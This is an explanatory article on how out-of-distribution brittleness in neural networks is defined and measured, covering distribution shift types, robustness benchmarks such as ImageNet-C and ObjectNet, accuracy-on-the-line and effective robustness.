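# Out-of-distribution brittleness of neural networks: how it is measured and what it reveals about learned representations

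## What counts as out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution brittleness is a large loss of performance in a neural network when its input data differ from its training data in a way that leaves the task unchanged and still solvable. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that inputs such as photographs or sentences produce the wanted outputs. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the typical case of a hospital that buys a new MRI scanner, whose images differ somewhat from those of other scanners because of its calibration, its vendor and the way staff acquire the scans. A system trained on images from the other scanners will do badly on the new ones, although the anatomy is the same. Such failures matter for using networks outside the laboratory and for understanding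 what they have learned.

The standard account of training begins with a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y the correct answer. In Kouw and Loog's example x is a patient's cholesterol level and y is "healthy" or "disease". A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The aim is a function f with a small expected loss over the whole of D, but nobody knows D in full. Training therefore minimises the average loss on the n examples that someone has collected:

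(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A flexible enough function can bring this average to zero by memorising the examples, so researchers hold back further examples from D as a test set. If they fix the network before they look at the test set, then by Hoeffding's inequality its accuracy on n test examples is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true accuracy on D, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.4 percentage points.

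This guarantee covers only the distribution D that produced the sample. Hoeffding's inequality relates a sample average to the mean under D and, as Kouw and Loog point out, does not bound the expected loss under a second distribution D′. No other inequality would help without an assumption about how D and D′ are related. Two networks can agree on every input D can produce and disagree on all others. They will have identical scores on any test set from D, but on D′ one may always be right while the other is always wrong.

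Data from the training distribution D are in-distribution (ID), data from a different distribution D′ are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Taken literally, this definition of OOD is very broad, because almost any two datasets differ in distribution somehow. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise the definition and replace it with four kinds of OOD data, called transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

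### Types of shift

The joint probability of inputs X and answers Y can be factored as P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) or as P(X|Y) · P(Y). The simplest shifts change one factor and keep the other fixed.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who trains a spam filter on a corporate mailbox and then imports its settings at home. Personal messages differ from professional ones in content, attachments and addresses, so the filter may well discard some of them, even though what makes a message spam has not changed.

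Label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. For example, a factory's machines may develop fewer faults after it adopts a better maintenance policy, but each fault looks the same as before. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). A hospital might train a system to predict "remission" or "complications" for flu patients and later widen its definition of a complication, so the same patient could now have a different correct label.

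Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of groups within the data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of language-processing research, gives the example of toxicity classifiers, which flag abusive comments. Some classifiers gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the word "gay" often occurs in toxic comments. They had learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training distribution but isn't the intended rule. Average accuracy can hide poor results on a small group. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of comments from a group that supplies 95% of the data, and on 60% of comments from a group that supplies the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 96%, but it would be 79% on a forum where the two groups post equally often. For this reason, many researchers also report accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

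The last type consists of new combinations of familiar parts. A child who knows "red", "blue", "cup" and "spoon", but has only heard of red cups and blue spoons, can still fetch a blue cup. In a model, this ability is called compositional generalisation, which the review defines as systematically recombining previously learned elements to map new inputs made of those elements to the correct output.

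Not all of these shifts can reveal brittleness. Concept shift changes the task, so a network that keeps giving the old answers is doing what it was trained to do. Label shift is a marginal case, because a change in how common each answer is calls for a different guess only when the input is ambiguous. Covariate shift, subpopulation shift and new combinations are the central cases, and in practice they often occur together. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give the example of a clinician asking about a new drug in a new patient population. They call shifts that occur together "compositional", which is confusing because the term has nothing to do with compositional generalisation here.

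### The classical bound and why it predicts so little

If the size of a shift is known, theory does offer something. Write acc_D(f) for the accuracy of a model f on D. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the general form of the classical guarantees:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here d is a distance between distributions, for instance the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any one event. The inequality holds because "the model answers correctly" is an event, and its probability under each distribution is the model's accuracy there. The two accuracies therefore can't differ by more than the total variation distance.

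Suppose 70% of photographs under D show daylight, 20% dusk and 10% night, while under D′ the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. Within each kind, the photographs have the same distribution under D and D′. The probability of a night photograph rises by 0.3, from 0.1 to 0.4, and no event's probability changes by more, so the total variation distance is 0.3. A model with 90% accuracy on D must therefore have at least 60% accuracy on D′.

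A model that is right on every daylight and dusk photograph and wrong on every night photograph scores 90% on D and exactly 60% on D′. A second model that is wrong on one in seven daylight photographs and right on all others also scores 90% on D, but about 94% on D′. The bound holds for both models but does not distinguish between them, because it does not depend on which photographs a model gets wrong.

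The bound is much looser for most real shifts than for this one. If a camera puts a single white pixel in the corner of each picture, and no picture in D had one, then a white pixel there has probability 0 under D and 1 under D′. The distance is then 1, its maximum, and the bound permits any accuracy from 0% to 100%, even though the change is trivial and many models would be unaffected. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey of methods for coping with new domains (sets of data with a common source or style), notes that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples. Redko and colleagues also note the difficulty of estimating it, and they define the distance with an extra factor of 2, which loosens the bound further.

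Ben-David and colleagues, who proved the first bound of this kind, later fixed part of this problem. They replaced total variation with a divergence that compares how often pairs of classifiers from the class under study disagree under D and under D′. A difference between the distributions counts only if it changes how often some pair disagrees. The new bound also includes the combined error of the best single classifier for both distributions, so if no classifier does well on both, the bound stays large however close the input distributions are. But the divergence grows with the flexibility of the class. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two intermingled samples that nonlinear classifiers could separate and linear ones could not, which gave two very different divergences for the same data. Large neural networks are extremely flexible, so the bound will probably be loose for them.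 Miller and colleagues also observe that bounds of this kind can make OOD accuracy predictable only by forcing it to be close to ID accuracy. The bounds therefore can't describe a drop that is large but regular, and only measurement can show whether such drops occur.

### Representations, probes and fine-tuning

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the activations for a given input are the network's representation of that input. In a typical image classifier, the final layer does little more than divide the space of representations with flat boundaries, so two images with nearly the same representation will almost always get the same label, however different they look to a person.

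A linear probe tests what information can be read from a network's representation. The researcher records the activations of an unchanged network for a set of labelled inputs, then trains a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a cut-off) to recover the labels from those activations. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) in effect did this with four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They trained a linear classifier on labelled examples to tell ImageNet images from images of other datasets. It still could not separate the two cleanly on the more challenging datasets, so the activations did not represent the difference in a form that a linear rule could fully extract. Success would not have shown that the networks use this difference, because a probe can find information that the network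 itself does not use.

Many current systems are trained in stages. Developers first pretrain a network on broad data, which for a language model usually means having it predict missing or upcoming words. They may then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. A foundation model is a network with broad pretraining that people adapt to many tasks. A fine-tuned network has, in a sense, two training distributions, which makes "ID" harder to define. Miller and colleagues use the term for the task-specific data. When they fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, they still count accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set as ID accuracy, but they acknowledge that the pretraining data have changed what the term means.

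### What brittleness is not

An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised to make a model err, as when a spammer keeps adding harmless words to a message until the filter lets it through. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists adversarial examples among the covariate shifts. This is formally right, but they arise differently from other covariate shifts. Miller and colleagues analyse a simple model in which each class is a cloud of points and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. For linear classifiers, accuracy before the shift then almost exactly determines accuracy after it. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction instead, this relation can break down, and classifiers that were equally accurate before the shift may differ widely after it. Brittleness concerns how often a model fails under a shift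 that nobody designed to make it fail, which an adversarial example doesn't measure because it shows only that a bad input exists.

OOD detection is the separate task of flagging unfamiliar inputs so that the system can refuse them or hand them to a person. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie, which it should reject because no food label is correct. Detection research concentrates on such cases of semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class that was absent from training. A test of brittleness needs inputs whose correct label is among those the network can choose. A network can do well at either task and badly at the other. It may label every pencil sketch of a cat correctly without flagging any as unfamiliar, or flag all the sketches and misclassify them.

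Out-of-distribution inputs can also be hard to detect. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between representations to try to pick out pictures of dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, so their representations overlapped.

Some inputs have lost the information needed to answer. If a photograph of a bird is so blurred that nobody can name the species, an error on it doesn't show a flaw in the network. Researchers usually check for this by giving the test to people. For *LAION-C*, a set of distorted images for testing vision models, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory experiment with human observers to establish how difficult the distortions were. Other researchers rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set by closely following the original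 procedure, and Miller and colleagues note that people do about equally well on both versions. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain a drop in a network's accuracy on the rebuilt set.

### Unfamiliar compared with what?

All of these definitions assume that the training distribution is known. Researchers can inspect the dataset of a small classifier. The makers of large foundation models collect much of the public web and often disclose only part of what they used, in which case the claim that a test is new to the model is a conjecture. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives an example from psycholinguistics. Experimenters test whether children have learned a rule of inflection by asking them for the plural of an invented word such as "wug". Researchers can ask a language model the same question, but without its training data they can hardly tell whether the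 word was new to it. Retraining the model with chosen material left out would remedy this, but it is too expensive at this scale. The review has a category called "assumed shift" for some of the studies that fit none of its three main types.

Wang and colleagues propose to make the question more exact by defining an input as OOD relative to a particular stage of training. They grade each stage by whether outsiders have a representative sample of its data, a partial picture, or nothing. A coding instruction in an odd format may be ordinary in pretraining but unlike anything in the later stage where the model learned to follow instructions. Failing on it would then show that the model had not followed the instruction, not that it lacked the knowledge. This refinement is useful, but outsiders still can't examine undisclosed data. Inputs are also not the only thing that can shift. *From Approximation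 to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes interaction protocols, goals, and even an evaluation's scoring rule in a language model's target distribution.

Even when the training data are public, it is hard to tell whether a test is OOD. A search for exact copies of a test item will miss paraphrases and near-duplicates, and the data can cover a test's whole domain without any item matching one in the test. Because of this second problem, called domain contamination, Li, Klein and colleagues doubt that older image tests are still OOD for models trained on web-scale data. They designed six new types of distortion, intended to be OOD even for a dataset as large as the web collection LAION.

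## How is brittleness measured in image models?

Researchers measure an image model's brittleness by comparing its accuracy on an in-distribution test set with its accuracy on a shifted one. The in-distribution set is usually the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photographs per class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's top-ranked class is correct, and top-1 error is the remainder. Two common baselines are AlexNet, from 2012, which has a top-1 error of 43.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and ResNet-50, a deeper network from a few years later, which has 23.9%. The shifted test sets differ in what they change and what they hold fixed, which limits what researchers can conclude from a drop in accuracy.

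### Repeating the original collection

The mildest test uses new images collected in the same way as the original test set, with no deliberate changes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure. They took candidate images with similar upload dates from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and gave crowd workers the original instructions for selecting images of a given class. They mixed original ImageNet images into the task to measure each one's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it, then sampled ten new images per class with matching frequencies.

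Accuracy fell by 11–14 percentage points for most models. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 test images, chance explains at most about one point of the drop. Years of tuning on the same validation images are also unlikely to explain it. If tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy because they came out of the most tuning, but they lost slightly less than the older ones.

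Recht and colleagues also drew two other test sets from the same pool of candidates. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank to 3.2 points. When they took the ten most frequently selected images in each class, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The selection rule, seemingly a detail of data cleaning, changed accuracy by 14 points, even though the researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand.

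The same sensitivity makes the original drop hard to interpret. A frequency estimated from about ten workers is noisy, so some mediocre candidates will score well by luck, and a set that matches the original on measured frequency may be harder. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, cite an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that correcting for statistical bias in the construction reduces the drop to 3.6%. ImageNet-V2 is therefore better evidence that small changes in selection affect accuracy than that networks fail on new data from the same distribution. It also does not identify what makes the new images harder, though Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photo filters and unusual poses as possibilities.

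### Corrupting the same photographs

Altering existing test images avoids the difficulties of collecting new ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, fog, snow and heavy JPEG compression. The object, its pose, its background and the correct label stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the corruption.

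Some corruptions are harder than others. To stop the hardest ones from dominating the total, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is a model's top-1 error on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. The invented error rates below illustrate the calculation for two corruptions.

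| Top-1 error (%) at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, new model | 30 | 36 | 45 | 54 | 60 | 225 |
| Fog, AlexNet | 60 | 68 | 76 | 84 | 87 | 375 |
| Noise, new model | 50 | 60 | 66 | 70 | 74 | 320 |
| Noise, AlexNet | 68 | 76 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 400 |

The corruption error is 225/375 = 60% for fog and 320/400 = 80% for noise, so the mean is 70%. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

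A model may have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. If the new model has a clean error of 24% and AlexNet 44%, the relative corruption error for fog is (225 − 120)/(375 − 220), or about 68%, and for noise it is (320 − 120)/(400 − 220), or about 111%. The new model is more accurate than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise reduces its accuracy more.

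ResNet-50 showed the same pattern, with an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed since AlexNet. That conclusion is a little harsh, because AlexNet makes so many errors on clean images that it can lose at most 56.5 points of accuracy, while ResNet-50 can lose 76. Still, higher accuracy on clean images does not always mean higher accuracy on corrupted ones. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%) but had a lower mCE (73.4%).

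*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, so comparisons across papers need some care. A larger concern is that robustness to artificial fog and noise may not carry over to natural shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reported that methods that worked against synthetic perturbations gave little or no consistent improvement on real data.

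### Changing the style

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disputed that finding with a new test set, ImageNet-R. It contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and origami figures. ImageNet's original annotators were told to leave such images out, so these styles were largely new to a network trained only on ImageNet. Crowd workers and then graduate students checked that each image showed the right object. ResNet-50's error rate was 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions.

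They then retrained ResNet-50 with data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Combining two augmentation methods cut its error on ImageNet-R to 53.2%, so augmentation can help with a real shift, but it did not help with every one. The same researchers trained networks to recognise types of business from storefront photographs taken in North America in 2019, and built test sets that each changed one factor, either the year, the camera or the country. Error rates roughly doubled on French storefronts, and no augmentation method helped much. Augmentation probably makes a network less dependent on texture and fine detail, which helps when those change.

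Their results also show why the gap alone is a poor measure. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to make it misclassify them, produced the smallest gap in their comparison, 43.5 points. Yet its error on renditions was the highest of all, at 68.6%. The gap was small because adversarial training also raised the error on ordinary photographs, to 25.1%. The next section explains how to adjust for accuracy on familiar data.

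ImageNet-Sketch, introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), tests only one change of style, from photographs to black-and-white sketches. Wang, Ge and colleagues searched the web for "sketch of" followed by each of the thousand ImageNet class names, removed wrong results by hand and kept 50 images per class, adding flipped and rotated copies to classes that had fewer. AlexNet identified 12.0% of the sketches, compared with 56.5% of ImageNet photographs.

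Both sets keep the classes fixed but show different scenes. A cartoon of a lighthouse lacks photographic texture, but it may also have exaggerated proportions and no background, and the total error doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

### Changing pose and background

People tend to share photographs of objects in their usual place and the usual way up, so a network can partly guess the object from its setting. To break this link, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid crowd workers to photograph household objects at home. They randomly assigned each picture one of four rooms, three camera angles and 50 rotations, and a box drawn over the phone's camera view showed workers how to hold the object. They discarded about half of the pictures, which left 50,000 images of 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared classes, six leading networks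 from 2012 to 2018 did 40–45% worse than on ImageNet.

The objects are mostly centred and unobstructed, so clutter is unlikely to explain this drop. But ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in more than pose and background. Its images are phone snapshots of objects the workers happened to own, while ImageNet's are photos that people chose to post. Barbu and colleagues recorded the room, angle and rotation for every image, so researchers can compare poses within ObjectNet, where these other differences matter less. They also acknowledge that ObjectNet contains only movable indoor objects and that some classes are still associated with particular colours.

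### Selecting the images that models get wrong

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 images. They downloaded large numbers of photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, deleted every image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and hand-picked visually clear images from the rest. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, of which 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter and 80 reached the final set. ImageNet-A holds the classes fixed and uses unaltered photographs, but does not control what the photographs show.

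On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% and the larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. Ordinary classifiers score at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. The best result in the original paper was 28.2%, from DeiT-base, a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture. Other networks also misclassified images chosen because one network had misclassified them, so the weaknesses were largely shared.

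Selecting images that ResNet-50 misclassifies biases comparisons against ResNet-50. Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 10% of photographs, independently of each other. On a test set made only of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although they are equally accurate on the original photographs. Real networks share many errors, so the bias is smaller in practice, but some of DeiT's lead over ResNet-50 may come from making different errors. ImageNet-A also can't be used to estimate how often a network would fail in use, because it leaves out nearly all the images that networks classify correctly.

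### Shifts met in use

WILDS, a collection of datasets assembled by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, tests models on distribution shifts that arise in practice. One task is to identify animals in photographs from camera traps that supplied no training data, so the backgrounds and lighting are new. Another is to find tumour tissue in microscope slides from a hospital that supplied no training data and may stain and scan slides differently. A third is to classify buildings and land use in satellite images taken in later years than the training images.

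This design comes closest to the practical question, but the data from a new hospital may be harder for any network. One check is to train a second network that also sees slides from the new hospital. If it does well on other slides from there, the drop is not due to harder slides. A drop is also hard to attribute to one cause, because a new camera trap differs in terrain, vegetation and animals at once. The storefront test sets reduce this problem by changing one recorded factor at a time, though French storefronts still differ from American ones in more than one way.

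The ImageNet scores above come from networks built between 2012 and 2021, most of them trained on ImageNet alone. Models trained on web-scale data have since done far better on many of the same test sets, but these sets may no longer be out of distribution for them. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020, when pretraining on about a billion Instagram images improved results on ImageNet-R. Because Instagram contains renditions, they did not count the improvement as evidence of robustness to a new style.

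*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, May 2026) measures brittleness on satellite data by pairing in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets that differ in source, period, place or sensor. Eight foundation models for Earth data, tested on 11 tasks, did around 20% worse out of distribution, whatever their architecture, size, pretraining or fine-tuning. They were about as robust as general-purpose vision models and networks trained only on labelled data. No model was consistently best.

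Researchers have also built synthetic tests for satellite models. *REOBench* (2025) applies twelve kinds of perturbation to high-resolution optical images and reports noticeable drops in performance across six tasks. *RSPDBench* (2026) criticises REOBench's severity levels for not matching the specifications of actual sensors, and simulates defects that real sensing and processing produce. ImageNet-C is open to a similar objection, because "severity 3" fog is a setting in a program and nobody knows how often it occurs in real photographs.

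### Average and worst-group accuracy

All the scores so far are averages, which can hide poor results on a small group. Suppose 60% of the satellite images in a test come from Europe, 30% from Asia and 10% from Africa. Model A is right on 90% of the European images, 80% of the Asian and 40% of the African, and model B on 82%, 80% and 72%. A has the higher average accuracy, 82% against 80.4%, but B is the better choice for someone who needs the classifier in Africa. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is 40% for A and 72% for B. The satellite task in WILDS uses this measure, with regions of the world as the groups.

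Worst-group accuracy is harder to estimate. For a group with 100 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 14 points, ten times the margin for 10,000 images. Taking the minimum also biases the estimate downward. If a model is right 80% of the time in each of 20 groups, and the test has 100 images per group, the lowest of the 20 observed accuracies will typically be about 72 or 73%. The measure also covers only labeled groups. If a network fails on all photographs taken in rain, but the dataset records only the continent, the failure may go unnoticed.

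### Comparing networks with people

Researchers usually rely on people to check that a shifted image is still recognisable, but the corruption error doesn't include this check. It compares a network's errors with AlexNet's, so it can't distinguish a network that fails on a recognisable frog from one that fails because noise has obliterated the frog. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues told their reviewers to be permissive to avoid favouring images that are easy for people. A small share of the poses are difficult for people too.

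Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%, far above any network they tested. The comparison somewhat favours humans, because the estimate is for graduate students, the group that had memorised the classes to build the set, and a person had already approved every image as clear. The gap is too large for these advantages to explain fully, but a fairer comparison would use people who had no part in choosing the images.

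Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures this with error consistency, which compares two observers image by image. The observed agreement c_obs is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Some agreement arises by chance, and if the observers have accuracies p and q and err independently, it is

c_exp = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

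Error consistency is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the observers achieve, a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two observers are each right on 80% of images, the agreement expected by chance is c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84% of images, κ = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 12% of the images, three times the 4% expected by chance. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

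Correcting for chance agreement matters most when accuracy is very high or very low. Wang and colleagues, who created ImageNet-Sketch, tested AlexNet and a further-trained version of it on the sketches. Both networks identified 5,025 sketches, AlexNet alone identified 1,098, and the further-trained version alone identified 1,617. The two networks therefore agree on about 95% of the set, but chance alone would give about 78%, because both are wrong on most sketches. The counts imply a κ of about 0.76, which is still high, as expected for two networks with a common origin.

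Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so a person who mistakes a wolf for a dog and a network that mistakes it for a teapot count as agreeing. It also can't reach 1 when accuracies differ. For observers who are right 95% and 60% of the time, the highest possible κ is about 0.15, so a strong network compared with people on a test that people find hard can get a low value for that reason alone. The estimate is also noisy when there are few images. *Beyond accuracy* uses simulation to find its confidence intervals because Cohen's original approximation proved to be wrong.

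The same statistic, κ, gives the size of the selection bias in ImageNet-A. If networks A and B both have accuracy p, then B correctly classifies a fraction p(1 − κ) of the images that A gets wrong. With p = 0.9, B scores 90% on a test set made of A's errors when κ = 0 and 45% when κ = 0.5, while A scores zero in both cases.

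## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unfamiliar data?

For many shifts, accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data very precisely. In 2021, Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 trained models. For each shift, they took models trained on the same in-distribution data, measured each model's accuracy on an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For ImageNet and the rebuilt ImageNet-V2, a straight line fits the points of 219 models with an R² of 0.996. R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit. R² was 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, and 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10.

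This pattern is known as accuracy on the line. The lines run below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal, so the models lose accuracy under the shift, but their ID accuracy predicts how much.

### Why the axes are stretched

The lines fit much better when both axes use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy p is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 80% has 0.84, 90% has 1.28 and 99% has 2.33. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.25 on this scale, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of 1.10. Probits have no upper or lower limit, whereas percentages stop at 0 and 100, so a straight line on ordinary axes can hold only over a limited range.

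In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted a line to the probit-transformed accuracies of 50 networks on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and obtained a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. AlexNet's accuracy of 56.5% on the original test set has a probit of 0.164, so the line predicts a probit of 0.946 × 0.164 − 0.309 = −0.154 on ImageNet-V2, or 43.9% accuracy. Recht and colleagues had measured 44.0%. Their best model scored 82.9% on the original test set, for which the line predicts 72.2%, the same as they measured.

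The simple model of two clouds of points from the first section shows how such a line can arise. Let the classes have centres μ and −μ and the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier's ID accuracy is then Φ(m/σ), where m is the length of μ along the direction in which the classifier looks. The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and pushes the clouds some distance in a random direction. The new accuracy satisfies

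Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + a small random term

The last term shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. All linear classifiers therefore lie close to one line with slope α/γ. However, the model puts this line through the origin, while the lines that fit real datasets well have negative intercepts. The proof also does not cover neural networks.

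Miller and colleagues also changed the size of the networks, stopped training early, and used as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Each change moved models up or down the line but not off it, with an R² of 0.99 in every case. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training images, fell on the same line as modern networks. On such a shift, knowing a model's architecture and training time adds almost nothing to a prediction based on its ID accuracy. A better architecture does improve OOD accuracy, but only by as much as expected from its higher ID accuracy.

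### Effective robustness

A training method that makes models more robust should lift them above the line. Effective robustness measures this as the difference between a model's OOD accuracy and the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

effective robustness = acc_D′(f) − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(f)) + b)

Here a and b are the slope and intercept of a line fitted to baseline models, usually ones trained only on the ID data.

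For example, if the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.4, a model with 80% ID accuracy has a probit of 0.842, and 0.842 − 0.4 = 0.442, which corresponds to a predicted OOD accuracy of 67.1%. If the model scores 75% OOD, its effective robustness is 7.9 points. For a second model with 90% ID accuracy, the line predicts 81.1%, so an OOD score of 79% gives an effective robustness of −2.1 points. The second model is still the better one to deploy because it is more accurate on both test sets. Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a training method helps with the shift itself.

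The gap between the two accuracies doesn't show whether a model is more robust than its ID accuracy predicts. On the same line, the predicted drop is 15.8 points for a model with 60% ID accuracy and 5.7 points for one with 95%, yet both have an effective robustness of zero. To interpret the small gap of the adversarially trained network in the previous section, we would need to know how well ordinary networks with the same 74.9% accuracy on photographs do on renditions.

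Pretraining on other data sometimes makes models more accurate on unfamiliar data than the line predicts. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet for several tasks. On the CIFAR-10 reproductions and the satellite images, these networks were more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data but stayed on the line. On photographs from camera traps, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining helps with new camera traps because ImageNet shows objects from more viewpoints than the traps in the training data do, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead.

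ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test set than the line predicts, so part of the usual drop probably comes from fitting the original CIFAR-10 data too closely. They still lost some accuracy, which suggests that the rebuilt set is also somewhat harder for current methods. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, also lies above the line, for reasons covered in the next section.

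### Equally accurate models that diverge

On some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy are not linearly related. In Camelyon17, the WILDS task of detecting tumour in small patches of slides from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance with two possible answers, to 95% on the new hospital's slides. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably.

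D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. Several rules fit the training data equally well, and an ID test doesn't show which one a network has learned. If tumour patches from the training hospitals differ from healthy ones in both cell shape and how they take up the stain, one network could rely on shape and another on stain. Both would pass the ID test, but only the one that relies on shape would stay accurate at a hospital that stains its slides differently. Small differences in training, even in the random starting values of the parameters, may determine which rule a network learns.

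The test set may also contribute to the spread. Patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so tens of thousands of them may be only as informative as a much smaller number of independent images. To explore this, Miller and colleagues built artificial CIFAR-10 datasets from many altered copies of a few images. Repetition in the test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy far more than repetition in the training set did. Some of the spread on Camelyon17 could therefore reflect how a network happens to respond to one hospital's slides, and a test on many new hospitals might show less of it.

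A simple corruption can break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² fell to 0.44. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning that its pixels varied together as they do in photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so independent noise adds variation that rarely occurs in the training data. Networks with the same ID accuracy can differ greatly in how sensitive they are to this variation.

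### When better ID models do worse

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) created shifts on which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. In one experiment, networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The researchers gave some of the images the wrong label and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, a spurious correlation that holds in the training data but not in general. They trained each network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested it on correctly labelled digits whose colour predicted the label less well. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy when more were.

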